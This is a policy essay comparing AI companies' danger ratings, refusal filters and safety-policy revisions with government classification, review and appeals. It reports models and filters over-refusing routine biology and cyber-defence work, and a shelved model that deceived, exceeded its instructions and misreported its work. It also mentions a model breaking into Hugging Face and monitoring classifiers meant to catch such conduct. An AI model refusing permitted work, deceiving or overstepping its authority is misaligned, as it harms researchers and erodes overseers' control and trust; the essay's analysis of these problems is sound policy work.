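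Most of these refusals came from filters that companies run separately from the model. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. The filters seem to react to vocabulary. A request to design something that binds to a snake toxin resembles antivenom work, but it may set off a filter because it contains the word "toxin". A request to produce a toxin can pass if the protein is identified only in an attached file. The comparison makes the filters look somewhat worse than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately hid the hazards from simple filters and do not regard every routine task as perfectly safe.

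Researchers blocked by one model can use another. Constantinides and Quick (2026), in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, asked several models how a soap-like compound helps remove human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, gave the best answers 85%. One of those answers cost five cents. This is a single question, but it shows that when alternatives exist, a needless refusal hurts the researcher less and a justified refusal prevents less harm.

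People who defend computer networks report similar problems. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used 2,390 real examples from a student cyber-defence competition. Models refused 44% of requests for help making systems harder to attack and 34% of requests to analyse malicious software. They refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.7 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argues that restrictive models hamper teams responding to attacks in real time. Bianco writes for Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products, so the argument needs support from measurements like these.

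### Trusted access

Companies can reduce the burden on researchers by checking who they are. Marshall and colleagues propose three tiers of biological content. Models would refuse a narrow set of the most dangerous requests from general users, limit answers about research with notable potential for misuse to verified scientists, and answer everything else for anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic already reserve some of their models' most advanced hacking abilities for vetted users.

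The break-even calculation shows why this helps. Suppose a kind of request has an 8% chance of contributing to harm if it comes from an anonymous user and a 1% chance if it comes from a verified laboratory. With a break-even of 5%, the company should refuse the anonymous user and answer the laboratory, so a single rule for everyone would get one of them wrong.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* reports that models refused more often when users said they were authorized to do the work, possibly because the models treated the claim as a sign of manipulation. These refusals frustrate honest users, but a model that accepted every such claim would be easy to fool, so the company has to verify users' identities outside the conversation.

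Professional credentials aren't enough to justify access either. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of people using Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. These users were scientists (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The people with the best claim to access are often those most able to misuse it, so vetting has to consider the project as well as the person. Vetting also takes time, which a hospital does not have during a cyberattack, and it may favour large institutions over independent researchers.

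### Ratings that came late or that others disputed

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the best-documented case of a company possibly rating its own model too low. METR questioned the company's reasoning nine months before Anthropic declared the threshold met. This timing fits the prediction, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic declared it late, because METR's own researchers mostly leaned towards "not crossed" as late as August.

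There is also some direct evidence of pressure under Anthropic's older policy, which carried the risk of a forced pause. At least one staff member who worked on the policy felt strong pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, but did not believe the company had made an unreasonable decision.

A company can delay adding protections even when they would block little legitimate work, as Google DeepMind apparently did with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company rated the model below its critical level for biological and other mass-casualty weapons but still deployed some precautions. In May 2026, Marshall and colleagues found that the model refused 46% of the questions it should have refused. By July 2 the figure was 74%, and nearly all the refusals came from Google's filters, compared with none in May. The share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage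 points.

However, a high rating does not guarantee stronger protection. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in biology, yet the model's refusal rate on these questions fell from 67% to 52% over the same weeks. OpenAI may have narrowed its filters to the most dangerous requests, which could be an improvement. But anyone going by the ratings alone would have expected GPT-5.5 to refuse more often than Gemini, and by July it refused less often.

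### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies have also acted much earlier than the calculation predicts, as with the precautionary ratings for biology in 2025 and for Astra's hacking abilities in August 2026.

OpenAI went further on September 28, 2026, and confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. It did worse than its predecessor on two tests covering staying within its authority and reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex the following month.

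OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product because of how the model behaved, not because OpenAI had determined that the model had crossed a capability threshold. The decision shows only that OpenAI will sometimes make a large sacrifice for safety.

That cost may also have been smaller than it looked. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so customers already had new products to use. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay lasted only weeks.

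OpenAI would also have borne more of the harm than usual. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work damages the businesses that pay for it, and they can switch to a competitor. If OpenAI bore 15 of the 20 units of loss, its break-even probability would be 1/16, or about 6%, which is close to the public's. Most victims of a biological attack would have no dealings with the company. On this reasoning, companies should be quickest to act on unreliable models and slowest to act on biological weapons. Yet they took precautions early in biology, which contradicts this prediction unless those precautions required little sacrifice.

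Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The calculation supports part of this argument. A company may make a good decision when its losses from a wrong rating happen to match the public's, but that doesn't assure a good decision in the next case, when the losses may differ.

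### When a high rating is cheap

Anthropic could act on ambiguous evidence about Opus 4 partly because its ASL-3 protections were ready and affordable. Suppose light safeguards cost a company 0.1 instead of 1, and it still bears only 2 of the 20 units of harm. Its break-even then falls from 33% to about 5% (0.1/2.1), the same as the public's in the original example. Making safeguards cheaper can therefore correct a company's bias as effectively as making it pay for more of the harm.

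A safeguard that places little burden on the company may still place a heavy one on other people. When a filter blocks a biologist's work, the biologist loses an afternoon or a project, while the company loses at most a customer. If the company bears only 0.01 of a loss of 1, its break-even point drops to about 0.5%, and it will block far too much, much like a classification official who bears none of the harm from excess secrecy.

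A company's bias therefore depends on which safeguards a rating triggers, and is not always toward rating too low. If the safeguards are filters that mainly burden users, the company may rate early and block too much, as seems to have happened in biology. If they include a pause or very expensive security, it has reason to wait. There are too few determinations to test this explanation properly, but it fits the record better than assuming that each company has a single bias.

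### Whether constant high ratings still inform anyone

Precaution that takes little effort has another drawback. If a company gives every model the same rating, no one can use the rating to tell which models are more dangerous. Suppose that 10 models in 100 are dangerous. If the company rates 9 of those 10 as High, along with 9 of the 90 safe ones, half of the models rated High are dangerous. Learning that a model is rated High should then raise someone's estimate of the probability that it is dangerous from 10% to 50%. If the company rates all 100 as High, the estimate should stay at 10%.

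"Secret" lost some of its meaning in this way, because a reader who has seen an empty report marked Secret has less reason to take the next marking seriously. AI users may be learning to take safety notices less seriously too. The notice that Constantinides and Quick quote from Opus 5.5 says the model has stronger safeguards because it is "more capable", and that these safeguards may flag work related to biology. A researcher who sees that notice after asking about soap learns very little about what is dangerous.

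A High rating is only partly comparable to a "Secret" marking. A classification marking works only if readers believe it and handle the document accordingly, whereas a company's filters run whether or not anyone believes the rating. A permanent High can therefore keep protecting the public after it has stopped being informative. Governments, business customers and others who use ratings to compare models lose out.

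Levels that companies rarely use are still informative. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4.8 but found that it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, so readers could place the model between ASL-3 and that threshold. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra was informative because the company had not given it to any earlier model. A company can also make a common rating more useful by saying publicly whether it is based on a positive finding or on precaution, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done in several cases.

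## Reviewing, revising and retiring the rules

Even a well-written rule for rating danger goes out of date. An adversary may learn a secret by other means, or models may improve until a test no longer distinguishes between them. Agencies' mistake has mostly been to leave old classification guides in force. AI companies revise their rules much more often, and critics suspect them of doing so when an old rule is about to become burdensome.

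### Keeping guides current

Agencies must review their guides at least once every five years. Under the Obama administration's order, reviewers must use an up-to-date assessment of the likely damage to check whether classified information still meets the harm standard. The reviewers must include officials with authority to classify and experts in the subject. An official who classifies something between reviews has a year to add that decision to a guide, and any change of substance needs a new signature. For the invented balloon Heron, raising the classification of its maximum endurance from Confidential to Secret would need a new signature, but correcting the phone number of the guide's author would not.

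The end date on each secret takes effect without a review, but the guide itself still needs reviewing. Heron's guide keeps maximum endurance Confidential for ten years after a document's date, so a memo written in 2026 would become unclassified in 2036. An analyst who still followed the same guide in 2035 would mark a new memo Confidential until 2045. From 2036, the same fact would be unclassified in one memo and Confidential in the other.

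In fiscal 2008, 67% of guides were out of date. The first government-wide review under the Obama order, in 2012, covered 3,103 guides, and agencies cancelled or merged 869 of them, or 28%. That figure doesn't show how much information became unclassified, because an agency that merges two guides may keep every entry.

Further rounds of review were due in 2017 and 2022, but they don't seem to have made review routine at the Pentagon. Nearly half the guides that the inspector general checked for the 2022 audit were overdue for review, and four of the 50 weren't needed. If the sample was random, officials had failed to cancel between about 30 and 290 unneeded guides among the department's 1,501.

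### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, or about one every four months. Its policy page, updated on December 2, 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current. The page also links to older versions and to marked-up copies showing each change, so outsiders can follow these revisions far more easily than revisions to a classification guide, which may itself be secret.

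Most of the changes involve better measurement, a changed threat model (a new view of how the harm would come about), or a weaker commitment. Some involve more than one of these, and one of the changes below strengthened a commitment.

| Version | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A written case that a model is far enough from a threshold replaces tests chosen in advance | Better measurement |
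| 2.0, October 2024 | Ability to survive and copy itself no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | Changed threat model |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Changed threat model, stricter |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests by the time models reach the current level | Weaker commitment |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Changed threat model and weaker commitment |
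| 3.0, February 2026 | No implied promise to pause; the strongest security becomes a recommendation to the industry | Weaker commitment |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons revised to fit the threat better | Changed threat model |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report | Stronger commitment |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fully unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance | Weaker commitment |

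Anthropic said it dropped the pre-specified tests because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. The new rule required the company to argue that a model was safely below a threshold, which is stricter than requiring it to pass a fixed list of tests. But without a fixed list, the board could no longer decide what counted as dangerous before anyone had seen the results.

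The autonomy threshold in the first policy covered models that could replicate and adapt without human help. Anthropic said it had set the threshold partly to have something in place while it worked out what the threats were. By October 2024 it believed that these abilities did not call for ASL-3 at the levels it had first considered. It kept them as a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and faster preparation of safeguards.

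Anthropic weakened two commitments in spring 2025, just before it first had to apply ASL-3 on May 22. On March 31, it dropped its promise to define the tests for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one. On May 14, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state.

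Anthropic justified excluding insiders by how it expected the harm to happen. With known biological weapons, it worried mainly that large numbers of people would get an unguarded model, and it considered a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards) a more likely route to that than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so it thought they added little to the risk. With automated research, it worried that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft. The argument about weapons has a weakness, because one thief who published the weights could give everyone an unguarded model.

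### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's promise to hold models back had always included an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception, allowing the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

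Under Version 3.0, Anthropic starts with a lower standard and raises it if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead, whereas previously it started with a high standard that it could lower if rivals were careless. Protecting model weights from state-level thieves became a recommendation for the industry instead of an obligation for Anthropic. Version 3.0 also removed the lower of two thresholds for automated research, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, along with the duty to make an affirmative case for safety at that point. Earlier the same month, Anthropic had said that it was getting harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold.

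Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. The weakened promises all concerned future models.

Three commitments in the current policy depend on competitors. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
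| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

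Anthropic's commitments don't require it to delay in the case that seems most likely, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second doesn't apply if even one rival is careless. Nor does either apply when Anthropic is uncertain, because both require strong or clear evidence about what other companies are doing in private. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

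The gap has mattered more since November 2026, when Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold for automated research. Zinner reports that the company based this on models it expected to build. The first commitment does cover an imminent, highly capable model, but OpenAI's recent progress makes it hard to see how Anthropic could have clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one too.

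### The dispute over the rewrite

Anthropic justifies version 3.0 by citing three difficulties that it had not expected to face together. Its tests could not show clearly whether models had crossed a threshold, the federal government had little interest in regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve the higher safeguards alone. RAND describes its top level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

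Anthropic also argues that pausing while other developers continued could make the world less safe, because those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gives more weight to what the old policy did inside the company. He thinks a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, as the ASL-3 goal of resisting jailbreaks was. That goal led many departments to cooperate on filters they would otherwise have prioritized differently. At the next level, staff could see no way to stop state-backed thieves in the time available without halting development, so they had to choose between long-shot projects and small improvements that would not meet the standard.

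Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have raised the alarm. A company that can no longer show its models are safe may still be far from showing that they are dangerous, so he thinks others would have treated a pause in that period as a false alarm. He doesn't expect much from the commitments about competitors either, and regards them mainly as a signal of intentions.

Critics reply that Anthropic loosened its rules as its models came close to triggering them. The timing supports the critics, since less than nine months passed between the February rewrite and the November determination. Under the old policy, people generally understood a threshold of that kind to require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky himself says the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models reaching the next level's thresholds within two years.

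However, he had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and he argues that waiting until the last possible moment would have sent a worse signal. Anthropic likewise said it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels. A revision shortly before the threshold is consistent with both sides' accounts, so the timing alone can't show which is right.

Williams and Freund also worry that Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the promise, because breaking it would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. Other companies might weaken their own rules without adopting Anthropic's new Risk Reports and published goals. Some people have also lost trust in Anthropic because it let them believe the promise was binding. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund add that if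 the real obstacle is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

They nevertheless came to view the rewrite more favourably. Anthropic could have kept its promise and either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to argue that each model added little risk, even when it added a lot. They prefer a company that admits it won't pause alone. Their argument about honesty is persuasive, but it assumes that Anthropic would not have paused, and later events complicate that assumption.

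On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive rejects stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that the industry has to slow down.

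These delays weaken the claim that Anthropic dropped its promise so that it would never have to slow down. They also weaken its argument that slowing down while others don't is too damaging, at least for delays of a few weeks. But Anthropic chose when to stop and can choose when to resume, whereas the old promise would have required it to wait until it had adequate safeguards.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind revised their rules

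OpenAI has revised its framework much less often. It published the first version in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. The second version cut the number of levels from four to two and dropped persuasion as a risk category. In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite, again when models were close to a threshold, but this time it tightened its practices.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's new monitoring, in which automated classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text it processes. They aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying, and they add about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI made this monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face,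 because it had underestimated what the model could do. The link between error and revision is unusually clear here, since the breach exposed the gap that the new requirement addresses.

OpenAI's rules also depend on competitors, but in the opposite direction from Anthropic's. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind can also accept weaker security than it recommends when rivals protect similar models no better.

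The policies lead to different results when companies know little about their rivals. OpenAI's requirements stay high because it has not confirmed any reason to lower them, while Anthropic's stay at the level of its own plans because it lacks the evidence that would raise them. However, OpenAI and Google DeepMind judge for themselves whether the conditions for an exception hold, so they may lower their initially higher requirements in a close race.

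Google DeepMind's recent revisions have mostly added things to rate, such as a level for manipulation and the tracked levels. Adding a level can look like tightening the rules even if it requires little of the company, which may be far below that level or may not have specified how it must respond on reaching it.

### Telling learning from retreat

A company that deliberately makes the first version of its policy cautious should expect to loosen it more often than tighten it as it learns. A reviewer therefore learns little from counting how many changes loosened the policy, and more from asking of each change whether the company had learned something new, whether the old rule was about to restrict the company, and what replaced the rule.

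| Anthropic's change | Something new learned? | Old rule about to restrict it? | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-specified tests dropped | Yes, from a year of testing | Probably not | A written case that the model is far from the threshold |
| Autonomy threshold downgraded | A changed view, with no specific finding cited | Unclear | More testing and faster preparation |
| Insiders excluded | Mostly an argument it could have made in 2023 | Yes, within days | None |
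| Pause and state-level security dropped | Partly: ASL-3 took great effort, and laboratory results were ambiguous | Yes, within months | Risk Reports and public goals |

By these criteria, dropping the pre-specified tests looks like learning. Excluding insiders looks more like fitting the rule to the protections Anthropic had ready, although a company may not notice that a requirement is badly aimed until it tries to meet it. Version 3.0 has elements of both. Anthropic did learn that its test results were ambiguous, but ambiguity alone is as good a reason for caution as for dropping a promise.

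A company could provide better evidence by rating the same models under both the old and the new wording whenever it changes a threshold. If the ratings agree, the company gained no immediate advantage from the change. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the company would have to explain why the old rating was wrong. It would also help if the company published in advance what would lead it to restore a dropped commitment. Anthropic's commitments about competitors partly do this, but they don't specify how much evidence about competitors would be enough.

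Anthropic says it will strive not to make the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed, so readers can check whether a changed goal became less ambitious.

One of Anthropic's goals was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who are paid to find weaknesses. Anthropic was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027, but it reported success in October 2026. This supports Karnofsky's view that a goal can motivate work even without a penalty for missing it. It is weaker evidence about goals that conflict with a release date, and Anthropic graded the result itself.

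### Whether any danger has proved smaller

Officials declassify information when its disclosure would no longer do the damage that justified the secrecy. The closest equivalent for a capability threshold is Anthropic's downgrading of autonomous replication in 2024. Anthropic said it had decided that the ability was less dangerous at the original level than it had assumed. But it kept the checkpoint, so the change resembles lowering a document from Secret to Confidential more than declassifying it.

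Companies removed other risks for different reasons, or without giving one. Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons in version 3.0 without explaining why. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to think them unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but outsiders can't tell whether it found the danger smaller, too hard to test or better left to governments. The same version removed references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had only listed as under assessment. Anthropic can hardly have removed them because the danger was shrinking, since six months later OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework because it didn't fit the criteria, which doesn't mean the company found it harmless.

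Ratings of individual models have not come down either. The main precautionary ratings of 2025 and 2026 have stayed in place or become positive findings. This is partly because a model's abilities don't fade the way a secret's sensitivity does, and new tools can increase them. But the danger can shrink if defences improve. A model that could break into most hospitals in 2026 would be less dangerous once hospitals had repaired the flaws it could find.

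The current thresholds would be slow to reflect such an improvement. With a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's in biology, a model stays above the threshold even after everyone can get the same help elsewhere. A company could borrow the end date from classification guides and require a fresh decision on each rating after, say, two years, or sooner if a named defence comes into wide use. Unlike a secret's classification, the rating should not lapse automatically, because a missed review would remove the safeguards from a model that was still dangerous.

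## Appeals, inspection and outside review

An analyst who finds one of Heron's launch times marked Confidential can challenge the marking, and a historian can ask the government to release an old report on the balloon. Either case can reach a panel that can overrule the agency. Nobody has a comparable right when an AI company decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

### Contesting a classification decision

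Under Executive Order 13526, people with authorised access are expected to raise a challenge if they believe in good faith that information is "improperly classified or unclassified", so they can argue for more secrecy as well as less. The order also bars retaliation against them. An agency has 120 days to respond to a challenge and 90 days to respond to an appeal, according to a copy of the federal rule on the CustomsMobile website. A challenger who loses, or who gets no response in time, can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP).

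Members of the public have a slower route, mandatory declassification review. The agency has a year to decide a request and 180 days to decide an appeal. After a final refusal or a missed deadline, the requester can appeal to the panel. The regulation, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), excludes information that is before a federal court, or that a court or the panel has reviewed in the past two years.

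The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), created in 1995, has members from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's staff. The CIA can add a voting member when the case involves CIA information. No agency is therefore the sole judge of an appeal against its own decision, and only the President can reverse the panel.

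In fiscal 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals from the public, covering 33 documents:

| Result | Documents | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Released in full | 20 | 140 |
| Released in part | 6 | 258 |
| Kept secret | 7 | 38 |

The panel sided at least partly with the requester on 26 of the 33 documents, or 79%. In those cases, agencies were still defending secrecy that a group of other national security officials considered unnecessary. The 79% rate can't be generalized to all secrets, because people tend to appeal when they expect to win and some of these documents were very old. One set concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961. Information that deserved protection then may be harmless now, so a reversal doesn't show that the first official was wrong.

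Appeals from inside the government are rare. The panel received one in fiscal 2024, from someone at the National Security Agency (NSA). It upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were classified. Agencies settle other challenges themselves, so there are more challenges than appeals, but few people seem to take a challenge as far as the panel.

The panel's main weakness is delay. The Laos appeal has a 2014 case number, which suggests that it waited about ten years. In fiscal 2024 the panel received 34 new appeals, decided 14 and closed 44 that were ineligible or had been withdrawn, so its backlog of about 1,200 shrank by 24. At that rate, clearing it would take 50 years. In August 2026 the backlog was still more than 1,200, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). More than half of those cases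 had reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline.

Under new procedures that ISOO (2026) issued that month, the panel can vote to send a case back to an agency that never answered. The panel's staff have 30 days to notify the agency, which has already ignored the request for a year and then gets another year to answer. This may shorten the panel's queue more than the requester's wait. Staff will track the returned cases, but the procedures set no penalty for missing the second deadline.

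The other main change is that agencies must now update their guides to match the panel's rulings and take those rulings into account in later decisions. Otherwise, if the panel released a report that gives Heron's maximum endurance, analysts would go on marking the same figure Confidential in every new document. The panel's staff will ask agencies to confirm that they have complied, and ISOO's inspectors will check. If this works, one successful appeal could correct thousands of future markings.

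### What inspectors can reach

ISOO can act without a complaint. It can issue binding directives to agencies, review their guides in detail and inspect their offices, and agencies have to cooperate. If it finds a violation, it can require the agency that classified the information to declassify it.

ISOO uses these powers on a small scale. In fiscal 2024, it inspected five agencies and examined nine guides. Agencies had about 2,200 guides left after the government-wide review of 2012, so examining them all at nine a year would take about 250 years. ISOO now uses data to choose which agencies to visit, which should help it find the worst problems sooner.

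ISOO is also part of the executive branch and takes direction from the head of the National Archives. The Public Interest Declassification Board is slightly more independent of the President, who appoints five of its nine members while congressional leaders appoint four, but it can only make recommendations. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the board was still asking for the release of 17 interview transcripts that the commission on the September 11 attacks had collected and wanted made public.

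### Who checks an AI company's determination

At Anthropic, people inside the company or connected with it provide the first check. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the trust normally receive the decision after it has been made. Their approval is necessary only when the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

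Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These protections resemble those for people who challenge a classification. Employees who think a Risk Report reaches the wrong conclusion can also say so in the internal feedback that Anthropic collects on each report. The feedback goes to the executives who approve the report, and then to the board and the trust, but the policy includes no way for employees to appeal the executives' decision.

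Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review covers procedure, not results, so it has the same limitation as an inspection that counts missing labels on secret documents.

A full external review of a Risk Report looks at the reasoning itself. Anthropic requires one when two conditions hold together:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
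- The public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the conclusions.

Anthropic's own staff decide whether each condition holds, although the board or the trust can declare a report significantly redacted even if the executives disagree. Under the first condition, wrongly finding that a model is below the threshold removes the requirement for the review most likely to expose the error. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to close this gap by requesting a review of any report.

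Anthropic has gone further than the rule requires. METR reviewed the August report three months before the company announced that it had met the threshold. The next report, due by about February 2027, should be the first test of the requirement, if Anthropic accepts that a determination about its overall pace makes particular models "highly capable".

Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review may not have close personal ties to its staff. The trust must approve the reviewers. They get the report within a week after the board and the trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic may withhold from them only what the law forbids it to share or what it must keep back to preserve its legal rights.

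Under this arrangement, METR has already publicly criticized the February and August reports. An agency rarely faces such criticism from an outsider who has read the secret evidence. But METR could only publish its view, and Anthropic's determination stands until Anthropic changes it. ISCAP, by contrast, can release a document over an agency's objection.

Government testers have a different limitation, which is that they answer to officials. The UK's AI Security Institute published its results on the two Astra models, which strengthened the case for OpenAI's Critical rating. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also reviews models, but Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the centre to pause publication. By November the centre had a new name, and officials had asked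 its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Testers may also miss the models that matter most. *After Mythos*, a national security policy memo by Rosen and Covino, notes that American testing agreements appear to cover only models that companies intend to release. A model that a company uses only for its own research could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research without any government tester seeing it.

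### Whether redaction is overclassification again

Anthropic used to guarantee the full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Since version 3.4 of its policy, it has guaranteed them to at least 200 employees, and staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explains that some information matters to the risk assessment but is too sensitive to share as widely, especially as the company grows.

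Restricting access to the full version is reasonable, because more readers mean more chances of a leak, and some of the details could help a thief or a competitor. But Anthropic also relies on employees to notice when the public version leaves out too much, and they can't do that without seeing what was omitted. The minimum of 200 readers is fixed, so the share of employees who can make this check may fall as the company grows.

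Anthropic's rules for redaction are looser than the government's rules for secrecy. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Anthropic may redact trade secrets and other confidential business information, and its list of permitted reasons is open-ended. It can also redact information without setting an end date, which classification requires. Officials who classify information must be able to identify or describe the expected damage, while Anthropic warns that its public reasons will often be "very high-level".

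The August report illustrates the risk. The public version put the acceleration of Anthropic's research below a factor of 2 but did not disclose that the private central estimate was only just below 2. That was probably the most important fact in that part of the report. It is hard to see how an attacker could have used it, though a competitor or an investor might have.

External reviewers examine Anthropic's redactions as well as its report, a check that classification lacks. They assess how much the company removed, whether they agree with its stated reasons, whether the result balances the company's interests against the public's, and whether any redaction bears on a point where they disagree with the company. A reviewer who can't reveal a redacted figure can still tell the public that it matters, much as METR did with its redacted evidence in October.

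Anthropic's secrecy recreates some of the conditions for overclassification, since the people who choose what to hide face few consequences for hiding too much. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic hides too much, because only the reviewers and some employees have seen both the redacted and unredacted versions. The company could easily reduce this doubt by giving each important redaction an end date, as a classification guide entry does. A figure for the pace of research might be commercially sensitive for six months, but probably not for ten years.

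### What the law adds

California's SB 53 turns some voluntary checks into legal duties. Besides publishing and following a framework, a large developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models used inside the company. When it releases a new model, it must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing those risks. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

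SB 53 also limits redactions to what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later compare what the company knew with what it published.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers.

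The European Union goes furthest on outside review. Signing its Code of Practice is voluntary, but it is a recognised way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send regulators a report on each model the code covers. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Under the act, the European Commission can test a model itself and require a company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Its enforcement powers began in August 2026 under the act's timetable.

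The American state laws are better suited to catching a company that breaks its own framework than one that applies it with poor judgement. Suppose California's attorney general believed a company had wrongly placed a model below its biological threshold. The company could reply that it had followed its framework and read the word "significantly" reasonably. A vaguer threshold would make that defence stronger. The European Commission can assess the danger for itself, so it would not have to win an argument about the company's wording.

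### The federal government's unpublished threshold

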